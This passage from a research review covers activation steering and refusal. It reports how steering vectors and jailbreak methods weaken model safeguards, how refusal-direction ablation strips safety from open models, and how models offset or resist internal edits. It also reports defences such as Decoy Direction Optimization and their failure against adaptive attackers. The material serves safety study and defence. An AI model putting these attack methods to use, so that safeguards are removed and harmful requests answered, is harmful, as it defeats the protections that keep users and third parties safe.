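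Steering also made jailbreak prompts more effective. One automated method, which keeps rewriting a request until the model answers it, succeeded on 77% of requests to the unsteered Llama 2, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other methods improved from 10% to 14% and from 20% to 26% under JSON steering, but each test used only 50 requests, so the gains amount to two and three extra successes. The later ICML 2026 abstract of *Steering Externalities* reports that vectors for two other harmless aims, truthfulness and reasoning, also weakened safeguards.

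*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, an audit published at the ACL conference in July 2026, covers a wider range of aims. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards or away from traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They made each vector from pairs of multiple-choice answers that differed only in the chosen letter. Then they sent the models the JailbreakBench requests, first as written and then inside two simple jailbreak templates.

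On the plain requests, steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. Even without a template, steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness raised its rate of harmful answers from 4% to 42%, and adding a template raised it to 80%. Other vectors made the models safer, including one that steered towards coordinating with other AI systems, which sounds more worrying than self-awareness. A vector's name is therefore a poor guide to its effect on refusals.

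### Overlap with the refusal direction

The proposed explanation is geometric. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation h has a position of at least 2 along a refusal direction r = (1, 0). A harmful request produces h = (3, 4), so h·r = 3 and the model refuses. The deployer now adds a style vector v = (−0.6, 0.8) with strength α. The new position along r is

(h + αv)·r = h·r + α(v·r) = 3 − 0.6α

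At α = 1 the position is 2.4, and the model still refuses. At α = 2 it is 1.8, and the model complies. The deployer only wanted to raise the second number, but the vector also points slightly away from refusal. A vector without this overlap, such as (0, 1), would leave the position at 3 at any strength.

The same arithmetic explains why steering and jailbreaks reinforce each other. Suppose a jailbreak prompt also lowers the position by 0.6. Neither the jailbreak nor steering at α = 1 is enough alone to make the model comply, but together they lower the position to 1.8, and it does. A steering vector that points partly toward refusal can instead make the model refuse harmless requests. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 2, a harmless request at position 1 moves up to 2.2, and the model refuses it. Li and colleagues found that a vector aligned with refusal sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

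To test the explanation, Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one) between each steering vector and the refusal direction. In five of the six models, this similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how much a vector changed the success of one jailbreak template. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made the template work better. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no such relationship. These figures may overstate how well the method would predict a new case, because they come from the template with the clearest effect and each model contributed only one data point per steering vector.

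The strong correlation suggests an easy repair, ablating the refusal direction from the steering vector before using it. In the example, this turns (−0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8) and removes the problem, but in real models most of the problem remained. For the five larger models, the repair typically reduced the average change in jailbreak success by only 15–25%. Under one template, Qwen2.5 14B's average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers can rebuild the part the repair removed. If so, similarity to the measured direction would be a good warning sign but not the main cause.

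Overlap with the refusal direction explains the effect of random vectors even less well. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 1/64. A push of 0.75 times an activation's size would therefore move it along the refusal direction by only about 1% of that size. Korznikov and colleagues also found almost no similarity between the harmful SAE latents and the refusal direction. They think the edits interfere with how the early and middle layers arrive at a refusal, which would fit the weak effect of edits to late layers. Edits therefore probably weaken refusal in at least two ways, by pushing activations away from refusal or by disturbing the computation that produces it.

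Xiong and colleagues found that the steered and unsteered models' predictions differed most over the first few tokens of an answer, where a model starts to refuse or to help. A model that has begun with "Sure" tends to go on helping. This pattern is compatible with both mechanisms. Their other evidence is weaker. In a two-dimensional picture of the activations, about 60% of harmful requests moved into the harmless region under either vector, but reducing thousands of dimensions to two distorts distances, and the researchers treat the boundary as an illustration.

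### How far the results reach

The experiments support the claim that steering can change a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to, but not the broader claim that steering is unsafe.

The strength of the edits is one reason for caution. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding one at 0.75 times the activation's size makes the activation 25% longer and turns it by about 37 degrees. That is a big disturbance, even if the model still does well on a multiple-choice exam. On the bomb-making request, SAE latents produced compliance 1% of the time at a strength of 0.75 and 0.2% at 0.5. A deployer who needs a much gentler push may see little of the problem. This concern applies less to the JSON result, because Xiong and colleagues matched the push to the level of real JSON prompts. It would still help to know how often the same models give harmful answers when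 a user asks for JSON in words.

The choice of models also limits these findings, since all of them are open, most are small by current standards, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Developers may have trained today's leading models to refuse more robustly, but size alone does not seem to help. In the audit, the average change under one template was 13.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, 20.6 for the 14-billion and 12.7 for the 32-billion. Most of the tests also left out the text classifiers that a commercial service might add, so they measured damage to only one safeguard.

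Automatic judges make the size of the effects less certain. Korznikov and colleagues had people check 100 answers that their judge had marked as harmful, and 94 were harmful. This check gives little information about harmful answers that the judge missed. Xiong and colleagues used two different judges to measure refusals on another set of harmful requests. For Llama 3, the compliance vector cut refusals from 25% to 11% by one judge's ratings and from 86% to 30% by the other's. Both drops were large, but the two refusal rates for the unsteered model differed by 61 points. For the JSON vector, the drop was just two or three points with either judge.

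A deployer who switches from a steering vector to fine-tuning would still have to check for unintended damage to the model's safety. *SteeringSafety* (2025) uses "entanglement" for cases where an intervention aimed at one safety behaviour unintentionally affects others, and it cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety made models less safe.

### Checking each vector before use

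The easiest check is to measure a vector's overlap with the refusal direction. This would catch a reversed refusal vector but miss most of the random vectors and SAE latents that Korznikov and colleagues found harmful. Deployers also can't assume that all formatting vectors are safe. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes a bullet-point vector that lies at a large angle to the direction opposing refusal and changes the format without affecting safety, but the JSON vector weakened refusals even though its purpose was equally innocent.

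A better check is to send harmful requests to the steered model and count how many it answers. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that this can work, because a latent that makes the model answer one harmful request often doesn't make it answer others. Testing more requests makes such failures much easier to catch. A vector that makes the model answer 5 of 100 harmful requests has a 58% chance of passing a test on ten of the 100 chosen at random, but only a 3% chance of passing a test on fifty. No finite test can cover every future request, and a provider offering thousands of latents would have a great deal of testing to do. For a deployer with one or two vectors, testing a few hundred requests is practical and would reveal most of the serious damage.

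Promptfoo's *Safety Steering Amplifies Jailbreaks* summarises a 2026 paper, *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, on steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The steered models still refused plain harmful requests, but jailbreak prompts succeeded more often. A deployer who tested only plain requests would have approved the steering vectors. Testing each vector separately is also not enough, because vectors that do little harm alone can do much more in combination. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the steered model itself, and to retest it whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

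When a vector fails, the deployer may be able to repair it. Xiong and colleagues rebuilt their compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions with helpful answers and 50 harmful ones with refusals. In this comparison, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 4% of plain requests without steering, 36% with the original vector and 5% with the new one. Under the automated jailbreak, the rates were 73%, 93% and 76%. The new vector kept some of the benefit, but the difference was a single answer, with Llama 3 refusing 1 of 100 harmless requests, against 2 of 100 without steering. A follow-up at an ICML 2026 workshop, listed by MCML, the Munich Center for Machine Learning, uses optimisation to find a single direction to subtract from a steering vector. Subtracting it greatly reduced the damage to safety, even under kinds of attack that the search had not used, and largely preserved the intended effect.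 This worked much better than subtracting the standard refusal direction, as Li and colleagues did, so the choice of direction matters for repairing a vector as well as for building one.

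## How models offset part of an edit

Li and colleagues suspected that later layers rebuild some of what a repair removes from a steering vector. Other researchers have measured this kind of effect. Many models offset part of an edit with no sign of it in their text. With the edit still active, one large model also sometimes stops mid-answer, writes that it has made a mistake and starts again. Neither finding shows that a model can tell it has been edited.

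### Detection, compensation and resistance

Detection is a model's ability to report that someone edited its activations. Compensation is any process in the model that offsets part of an edit's effect. Resistance is the degree to which the model's behaviour stays the same after an edit, whatever the cause. Each can occur without the other two.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then added a vector for a concept in some trials and nothing in others. The models sometimes reported the injection and named the concept before it had appeared in their text, so they could not have inferred it from their own words. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports similar results for open Qwen and Llama models. Qwen raised no false alarms in 30 control runs and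 Llama raised none in 50, but both often named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. Reporting an edit does not undo it, and in *Steering Awareness*, models trained to report edits became easier to steer.

Compensation can fail to preserve a model's behaviour even when it offsets most of an edit. Suppose a model scores refusal 3 points above compliance. An attacker's edit lowers the refusal score by 10 points, and later layers restore 6 of them. Refusal is now 1 point behind, so the model complies. Its answer may show no sign of the edit or the compensation.

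Behaviour can also survive an edit because the editor picked a poor direction, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a model has any defence. For example, if refusal depends only on the first number of the activation h = (3, 4), adding (0, −2) changes the activation but not the refusal, even if the model neither detects the edit nor compensates for it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found that the success of steering varies markedly between concepts. Steering tended to work better when the activations of the contrasting example texts separated more cleanly. In a synthetic test with known feature directions, cleaner separation also correlated with steering vectors closer to the true direction.

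### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study of compensation, used two measures of how much a layer matters. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For the direct effect, they calculated how far the layer's addition to the residual stream directly raises the answer's logit (a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities). For the total effect, they measured how far the logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

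For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect, because later layers changed their output. The total effect would be expected to be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, but on average they never restored all of it.

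The Hydra effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. An earlier guess about the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. But the Chinchilla model, which shows the effect, was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes damage a component by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the damage.

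Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at smaller edits on more varied text. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work separately, and the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time in several model families. They measured self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the actual change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and its removal costs only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcorrected and predicted the right token more strongly without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

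Part of it comes from simple division. Before a transformer computes its final logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream a little smaller, so the new divisor S′ is smaller too, and everything left in the stream counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a correct token's logit of 10. If removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02·10 + 1.02·(−0.5) = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even though no later layer behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of the self-repair they measured. They trace another part to small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase some of what the head writes and erase less when the head is removed.

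### Opposition that exists before the edit

Because of those erasing neurons, it is unclear whether self-repair is a reaction to damage at all. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that it mostly is not. The paper calls a component a counterweight if it opposes another component's signal in proportion to that signal's strength, in both edited and unedited runs.

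In a simplified example with invented numbers, a signal adds 10 points to the right answer's lead and counterweights subtract 4, leaving a lead of 6. Deleting the signal removes its 10 points, but the opposing 4-point subtraction disappears too. The lead therefore falls by only 6 points, from 6 to 0. An observer who expected a loss of 10 could easily conclude that the model had repaired 4 points of damage.

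A true backup, which does nothing until the signal is gone, would also produce a loss of 6, because the lead would start at 10 and the backup would supply 4 after the deletion. Weakening the signal instead of deleting it distinguishes a backup from counterweights. At half strength, the counterweights subtract only 2 points, while a backup that activates only when the signal is almost gone still adds nothing.

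Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The models had to judge whether a statement was true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one attribute and had the opposite answer. In every model, one or two neurons carried much of the signal for the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues gave these neurons the values they take on the partner statement. The models offset part of this edit, but their overall preference for the right verdict still fell by 53–57%.

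To weaken the signal by degrees, they set a core neuron's activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the midpoint between its values on the two statements and Δ is the partner's value minus the original one. Say a neuron has the value 8 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so that m = 5 and Δ = −6. For the true statement, λ = 1 gives the normal value of 8. At λ = ½ the value is 6.5, at λ = 0 it is 5, which favours neither answer, and at λ = −1 it is 2, the value for the false statement. So λ is the strength of the signal that remains, and a negative λ means that the signal now points to the wrong answer.

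They then measured what each later component contributes to the right verdict while the core neurons stay at a given λ. The contributions followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. A counterweight has a negative γ. If γ is positive, the component passes the signal on, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. In the invented example, the counterweights have own = 0 and γ = −4:

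| Remaining signal λ | Signal's contribution | Counterweights' contribution | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| ½ | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −10 | 4 | −6 |

In the last row, the counterweights push toward the right answer because the signal they oppose now pushes toward the wrong one. Real counterweights did the same when the researchers weakened and then reversed the core signal. One Qwen neuron went from taking 5.7 points off the right verdict to adding 8.7.

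Of the 81 later components tested, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the results at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then checked it at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65–91% of the variation at these new points, depending on the model, and were typically off by 9% of a component's full range. This is good evidence that the components respond gradually rather than like a switch, though other smooth curves might fit as well.

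Two more findings support the claim that the opposition is there all along. Some of the counterweights measurably worked against the right verdict in unedited runs. In the model's weights, the more closely the vector a core neuron writes matched what a later component reads, the steeper that component's slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55–0.82. However, the match does not show whether the component will oppose the signal or pass it on, and it predicts a component's contribution in unedited runs about as well as it predicts the slope.

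The law holds only for |λ| ≤ 1, which covers the strengths that arise naturally in a pair of statements. Beyond full reversal, the response levels off. An edit can leave this range unintentionally. In the example with values of 8 and 2, setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = 2(5 − 0)/(−6), or about −1.67. The neuron then points to "false" more strongly than it does on a false statement. Directional ablation also sets a value to zero, so it can overshoot if zero is not the neutral point along its direction.

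Ahmad and colleagues think counterweights are the single mechanism behind self-repair that Rushing and Nanda doubted existed. They also tested GPT-2 Small, an old model in which researchers had earlier identified "backup" attention heads. Seven of the ten heads their edit could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. In the components they checked, the division step accounted for at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two estimates come from different components and text, so both may be right.

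The Chinchilla results partly fit the counterweight account. The late MLPs suppressed the leading token before any edit and suppressed it less afterwards, as counterweights would. Layer 20's attention may have been a counterweight or a real backup, and only a test at several signal strengths would show which. The main experiment covered a single task and read the verdict from a single token. It selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about models in general. It is still unknown whether the law holds while a model writes a long answer.

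### Layers that cancel their neighbours

Whole layers can oppose each other in unedited runs too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven open model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the cosine similarity between the two contributions averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs of layers. If the two contributions are equal in length, a similarity of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

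Models learn this opposition during their initial training. In checkpoints of OLMo 7B, it was not consistently present after 5% of training, but it had appeared by 21% and kept growing. When Patrawala and colleagues edited a layer by doubling its contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and the response was close to linear. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added some of it back, especially early in the model.

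The next layer does not treat all directions alike. If someone adds a small vector Δ to its input, and the layer responds along the same direction with strength μ, then the stream afterwards contains

Δ + μΔ = (1 + μ)Δ

An edit disappears when μ = −1, passes through unchanged when μ = 0, and grows by half when μ = 0.5. Patrawala and colleagues found one cluster of μ values near −1 and a smaller one near 0.5 among the strongest directions in a layer's output. Two steering vectors of the same length could therefore have very different effects one layer later. But the formula is a local approximation for small edits, and many steering vectors are large.

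This may help explain why steering can require such large edits. In earlier work, researchers had to raise some features to as much as ten times their highest observed value. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that increases this large may be needed to overwhelm the model's correction, whose capacity starts to shrink once a layer's contribution has more than doubled. They did not test this with steering vectors.

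Their finding supports the idea that opposition exists before any edit, but it probably describes a different mechanism from Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights. The Gemma counterweight in layer 38 responded to core neurons in layers 28 and 33, which are not adjacent to it. GPT-2 has counterweights but no general opposition between adjacent layers.

### Restarting in mid-answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, describe a kind of recovery that is visible in the model's text, unlike the compensation described above. They asked models ordinary questions while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it with an SAE latent for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait,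 I made a mistake!" and explained probability. Another language model, acting as judge, scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. Steering was active throughout, and the second attempt included a stray reference to a law of optics.

McKenzie and colleagues call this Endogenous Steering Resistance, or ESR. They tested five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on 38 questions, with topics ranging from adding fractions to folding a fitted sheet. They set the steering strength separately for each SAE latent so that first attempts scored about 30 on average. The judge split an answer into separate attempts only where the model explicitly started again. They counted an answer as ESR if it contained a restart and its last attempt scored higher than its first.

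Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved in 3.8% (its ESR rate). The ESR rate was below 1% in each of the other four models, which have between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of the models restarted in any of 7,892 answers. The 70B model also restarted most often when four other models judged the answers. Steering with vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave an ESR rate of 3.6%, so the effect does not depend on SAEs, although that figure comes from only 278 answers.

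These results do not show that larger models resist steering better. The 70B model was the only one of its size, and its training differed from that of the others. McKenzie and colleagues steered it at layer 33, chosen because it gave clearer results. Their measure also misses cases where a model returns to the question without saying so. They tried a second judge to detect these silent recoveries but dropped it as unreliable, because answers it rated 8 or more out of 10 got an average of 3.3 from a human.

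Restarts were most common at intermediate strengths. In a separate test with ten levels of steering, the ESR rate of Llama 3.3 70B peaked at 1.0%, at a strength slightly below the one used in the main experiment. Weaker steering often left the answer on topic, so there was nothing to correct, while stronger steering made the text break down into repetition. The peak was lower than the main experiment's 3.8% because this test did not tune the strength to each latent, so the steering was too weak for some latents and too strong for others.

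McKenzie and colleagues found a much larger effect when they added one sentence telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. The share of answers with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the ESR rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts led to a better answer with or without the instruction, so the instruction made the model restart more often but did not make it better at recovering. The instruction may simply have made phrases such as "wait" more likely.

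Fine-tuning produced a similar split. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic responses that go off topic, acknowledge the mistake and then answer properly, computing the loss only on the corrected part. The model then restarted more often under steering, but its restarts succeeded no more often than before. They did not steer the model during training, and doing so might have taught it more.

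To find features involved in the restarts, they also compared answers paired with the right question to answers paired with the wrong one, and found 26 SAE latents that differed. Setting all 26 to zero during steering cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and the ESR rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Silencing random latents with similar activity did not lower either rate. On 20 new questions, the ESR rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, but each condition had fewer than 240 answers, so the difference is about three answers.

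The 26 latents therefore seem to contribute to restarts without being necessary for most of them. They are not all off-topic detectors. About half were more active on answers that matched the question or showed little difference, and silencing only the eight that were more active on matching answers also lowered the ESR rate.

### Does the model monitor itself?

A model reads its own text as it writes, so it could react to a paragraph about body positions in an answer about probability without any access to the steering itself. A restart alone therefore doesn't show that the model has noticed the interference, although the lay summary on the conference page of *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* suggests something similar when it says that a model sometimes "notices the problem mid-answer".

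McKenzie and colleagues tested this by having the same model continue the openings of steered, off-topic answers as its own, with steering switched off. The model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening. With steering on, it restarted in only 2–3% of cases for the same questions. (This is lower than 7.4% because the test needed long off-topic openings, which excluded answers that the model had corrected early.) About 95% of the restarts without steering improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and active steering seems to make restarts both less frequent and less likely to improve the answer.

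That leaves the question of how the model stays on topic afterwards, with the steering still pushing it away. Once it has written a few sentences about probability, those sentences make further sentences about probability more likely. To see how much this explains, McKenzie and colleagues took 447 ESR episodes and scored the steered text for relevance in three conditions:

| What came before the scored text | Average relevance |
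|---|---|
| No opening text | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

The model's own recovery raised the score by about 46 points. On-topic text raised it by about 22, so it accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The other half could come from the wording of the restart, which may reject the wrong topic more firmly than neutral text does. It could also come from internal processes such as those involving the 26 latents, which stayed about twice as active as normal after the correction.

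The comparison may also overstate the unexplained half. An ESR episode is defined as one in which the later attempt was better than the first. If all 447 episodes met that definition, the recoveries included only successes, whereas the continuations after matching text also included failures. A fairer test would restart the steered model many times from the same correction phrase and score every result.

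The evidence for self-monitoring is modest. Llama 3.3 70B can react to its own off-topic text, and something beyond general on-topic context may help it stay on course. But these results can be explained without assuming that the model detects the edit in its activations. The studies of injected concepts offer better evidence of internal detection, because models reported a concept before writing about it. However, researchers had already raised the possibility of an injection, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism produces restarts. Restarts may be more closely related to the ability to cope with damaged prompts. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) found that models with 1 to 32 billion parameters often answer correctly when words are missing or misspelled. They treat this ability as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

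No independent group appears to have repeated the ESR experiments by early December 2026. The closest is an informal test in the blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, which tried to steer Gemma 3 models into answering "owl" when asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). Smaller models gave the wrong answer at some steering strengths, while larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. The test used one simple steering method and a handful of questions, and it did not count restarts. Its author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, so a single vector can't easily override them. If so, the larger models resisted the steering without detecting it.

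The most important case for safety controls, steering that affects whether a model refuses, is still untested. McKenzie and colleagues steered only towards irrelevant topics, and they list steering towards harmful content as an open question. They also filtered out abstract latents, such as one for rejecting a user's request diplomatically, because models have trouble recognising such steering as abnormal. Restarts may well be rarer for edits that affect refusal, because the text offers no obvious sign that the model has gone off-topic. A model steered to answer a dangerous request is still answering the question, and a refusal caused by a developer's vector is also a normal reply. Nobody has yet measured how often a model would recover from either edit, or whether silent compensation would weaken both equally.

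## The case for building in resistance to edits

Models offset some edits without anyone having designed them to. A developer can also build in resistance deliberately, by changing a model before release so that its safeguards survive internal edits. The argument for this kind of hardening has five premises:

1. Hostile parties can edit the activations or weights of some models.
2. They can also remove any control outside the weights, so lasting protection has to be in the weights.
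3. Hardening makes their edits less successful.
4. It still does so when they adapt to it.
5. Its costs are acceptable.

Attackers can almost certainly edit the weights of open-weight models and discard outside controls. Hardening works well against the attacks it was designed for. The weakest part of the case for hardening is the assumption that it keeps working once attackers adapt.

### Who strips safeguards, and what is left

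People already remove refusals from open models on a large scale. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, cite an audit of public repositories that found over 8,600 checkpoints with modified safety behaviour. More than half were in a format suited to home computers, and people had downloaded such checkpoints tens of millions of times. Free tools now automate the editing, so users don't need to know anything about machine learning.

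Many people who use a stripped model never edit anything themselves. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users to actors with a developer's resources, and point out that a skilled group can strip a model and publish the result for everyone else. Hardening that stops 99 of 100 would-be editors may therefore achieve little if the hundredth shares a working copy. To keep a stripped version out of circulation, hardening has to stop the most capable person who is willing to publish one. Hardening that stops only less capable editors still delays editing and makes it take more resources.

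Outside controls offer little protection once a model's weights are public. Developers can release a guard model, which screens prompts and answers, with the main model. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the weights can trivially disable it, though it still helps prevent accidental misuse and deters unsophisticated attackers. They also cite evidence that larger models gain more dangerous capability when someone removes their safeguards, so the danger grows as open models improve.

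For a closed model, whose outside controls stay in place, hardening adds protection mainly against thieves and intruders.

A model can be safe because it never learned how to do something dangerous, and this protection is in the weights, just as hardened refusals are. Even for open models, developers therefore have to compare hardening refusals with this alternative, as well as with doing nothing, before concluding that they should do it.

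### Defences that retrain the model

Most early defences changed how the developer trains the model. Latent adversarial training (2024) disturbs a model's activations during training and trains the model to behave safely anyway. ReFAT (2024) uses a more specific disturbance, removing the refusal feature. Circuit Breakers (2024) redirects the internal states that lead to harmful answers, and RepBend (2025) reshapes how the model represents harmful and harmless text.

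The first defenses against refusal ablation looked effective. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that ReFAT cut the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. Another method cut attack success by about 95% by randomly ablating the refusal direction during fine-tuning, so that models learned to rebuild it. A third spread the refusal over more of the answer's tokens, and ablation then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models.

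In these studies, attack success usually means the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answers, as judged by other language models. A rate of 18% means that an attacker ends up with a model that still refuses most harmful requests, not that 18% of attackers succeed.

Developers have to repeat retraining for every new checkpoint, and each run takes 1 to 15 hours on a high-end graphics processor for a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Muhamed and colleagues wanted a defence that developers could add to a finished model in minutes.

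### Decoy Direction Optimization

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) interferes with the measurement that the standard attack depends on. Attackers, like researchers, find the refusal direction by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. DDO adds a second, much stronger difference between the two averages that is unrelated to refusal. The attacker then measures mostly this decoy and ablates the wrong direction.

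The defender first measures the true refusal direction r at each layer, using 128 harmful and 128 safe prompts. They then choose MLP neurons that contribute little to the model's output, just one per layer in the simplest version. They rewire each neuron to read the activation's position a along r and to write a decoy vector u at right angles to r:

decoy = s·βa²σ(βa)·u

The numbers s and β set the strength. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and it nearly switches the neuron off when a is well below zero. With s = β = 1, the decoy's strength is 8.6 at a = 3, but only 0.7 at a = 1 and 0.4 at a = −3. Harmful prompts lie further along r, so they get a much larger decoy.

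For example, suppose the average activation is (3, 4) on harmful prompts and (1, 4) on harmless ones. The attacker scales the difference, (2, 0), to length one and correctly finds the refusal direction, (1, 0). If the decoy adds 10 to the second number on harmful prompts, the difference becomes (2, 10), and the attacker's estimate becomes about (0.20, 0.98). The estimate's cosine similarity with the true refusal direction drops from 1 to about 0.20.

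Muhamed and colleagues prove an upper limit on this similarity. For an attacker who ablates a single direction, it is

similarity ≤ ρᵣ / (D − ρ)

where D is the decoy's size in the measured difference, ρ is the size of everything else in that difference, and ρᵣ is the part of the rest that carries refusal. The limit applies when D is larger than ρ. In the example, D = 10 and the rest is pure refusal, so ρ = ρᵣ = 2 and the limit is 2/(10 − 2) = 0.25.

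A low similarity does not guarantee that refusal survives. Ablating the difference between two averages always makes the averages equal at that layer, with or without a decoy. In the example, both end up at about (0.19, −0.04). But refusal can survive if later layers add it back. Suppose a later layer writes (2, 0) after the ablation has removed the decoy. Ablating the true direction would remove all of this, while ablating the corrupted one would leave about (1.92, −0.38). This may help explain why Muhamed and colleagues found that, in models where a few layers control refusal, decoys have to come before those layers.

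The decoy vectors also need training. At each step, the defender simulates the attack on the current model and adjusts the decoys so that the attack changes the model's answers as little as possible. The rest of the training objective keeps the model refusing harmful requests, keeps its answers to safe ones the same, and prevents it from starting a refusal with "Sure". Random decoys lowered attack success on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 85% to only 72%. Training without the simulated attack lowered it to 43%, and the full method lowered it to 1.8%.

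Finally, the defender writes the rewired neurons into the weights and leaves all other weights unchanged. The finished model runs as fast as before. The procedure takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor.

Simpler tricks did not work. For example, when Muhamed and colleagues only rotated the refusal direction, attacks still succeeded 68% of the time, because an attacker can measure the direction again in the published model. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) instead hides the refusal signal behind random stand-ins and corrects the later matrices so that the model behaves as before. After an attack, the defended Llama 3 8B had a refusal score only 2.16 points higher than the undefended model. Gemma 2 9B gained 14.70 points but lost more of its usefulness.

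### How well the defences hold

Muhamed and colleagues compared DDO with retraining methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They tested them against the standard attack, a public tool that automatically searches for the best weight edit, and an adaptive attacker who repeats the attack for up to eight rounds. The table gives attack success in percent.

| Defence | Standard attack | Automated tool | Adaptive attacker, worst round |
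|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | – |
| DDO | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 |

Hardening works against the standard attack. DDO also kept the attack success rate below 10% in five other model families, including Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Mistral.

The defences differ much more against the automated tool. ReFAT was nearly as good as the others against the standard attack but offered almost no protection against the tool. Latent adversarial training showed the same pattern, with rates of 6.8% and 82.3%. RepBend did far better than DDO against it. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training spreads refusal over many weights, whereas a few rewired neurons are easier for a search to work around.

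Every defence in the table failed against the adaptive attacker in more than half of the cases, but the attacker also ended up with a worse model. After eight rounds, the DDO model scored 5.82 out of 10 for conversation quality, compared with 7.89 for the original Llama with neither defence nor attack. A defence that forces attackers to accept a worse model has some value, even if that model no longer refuses.

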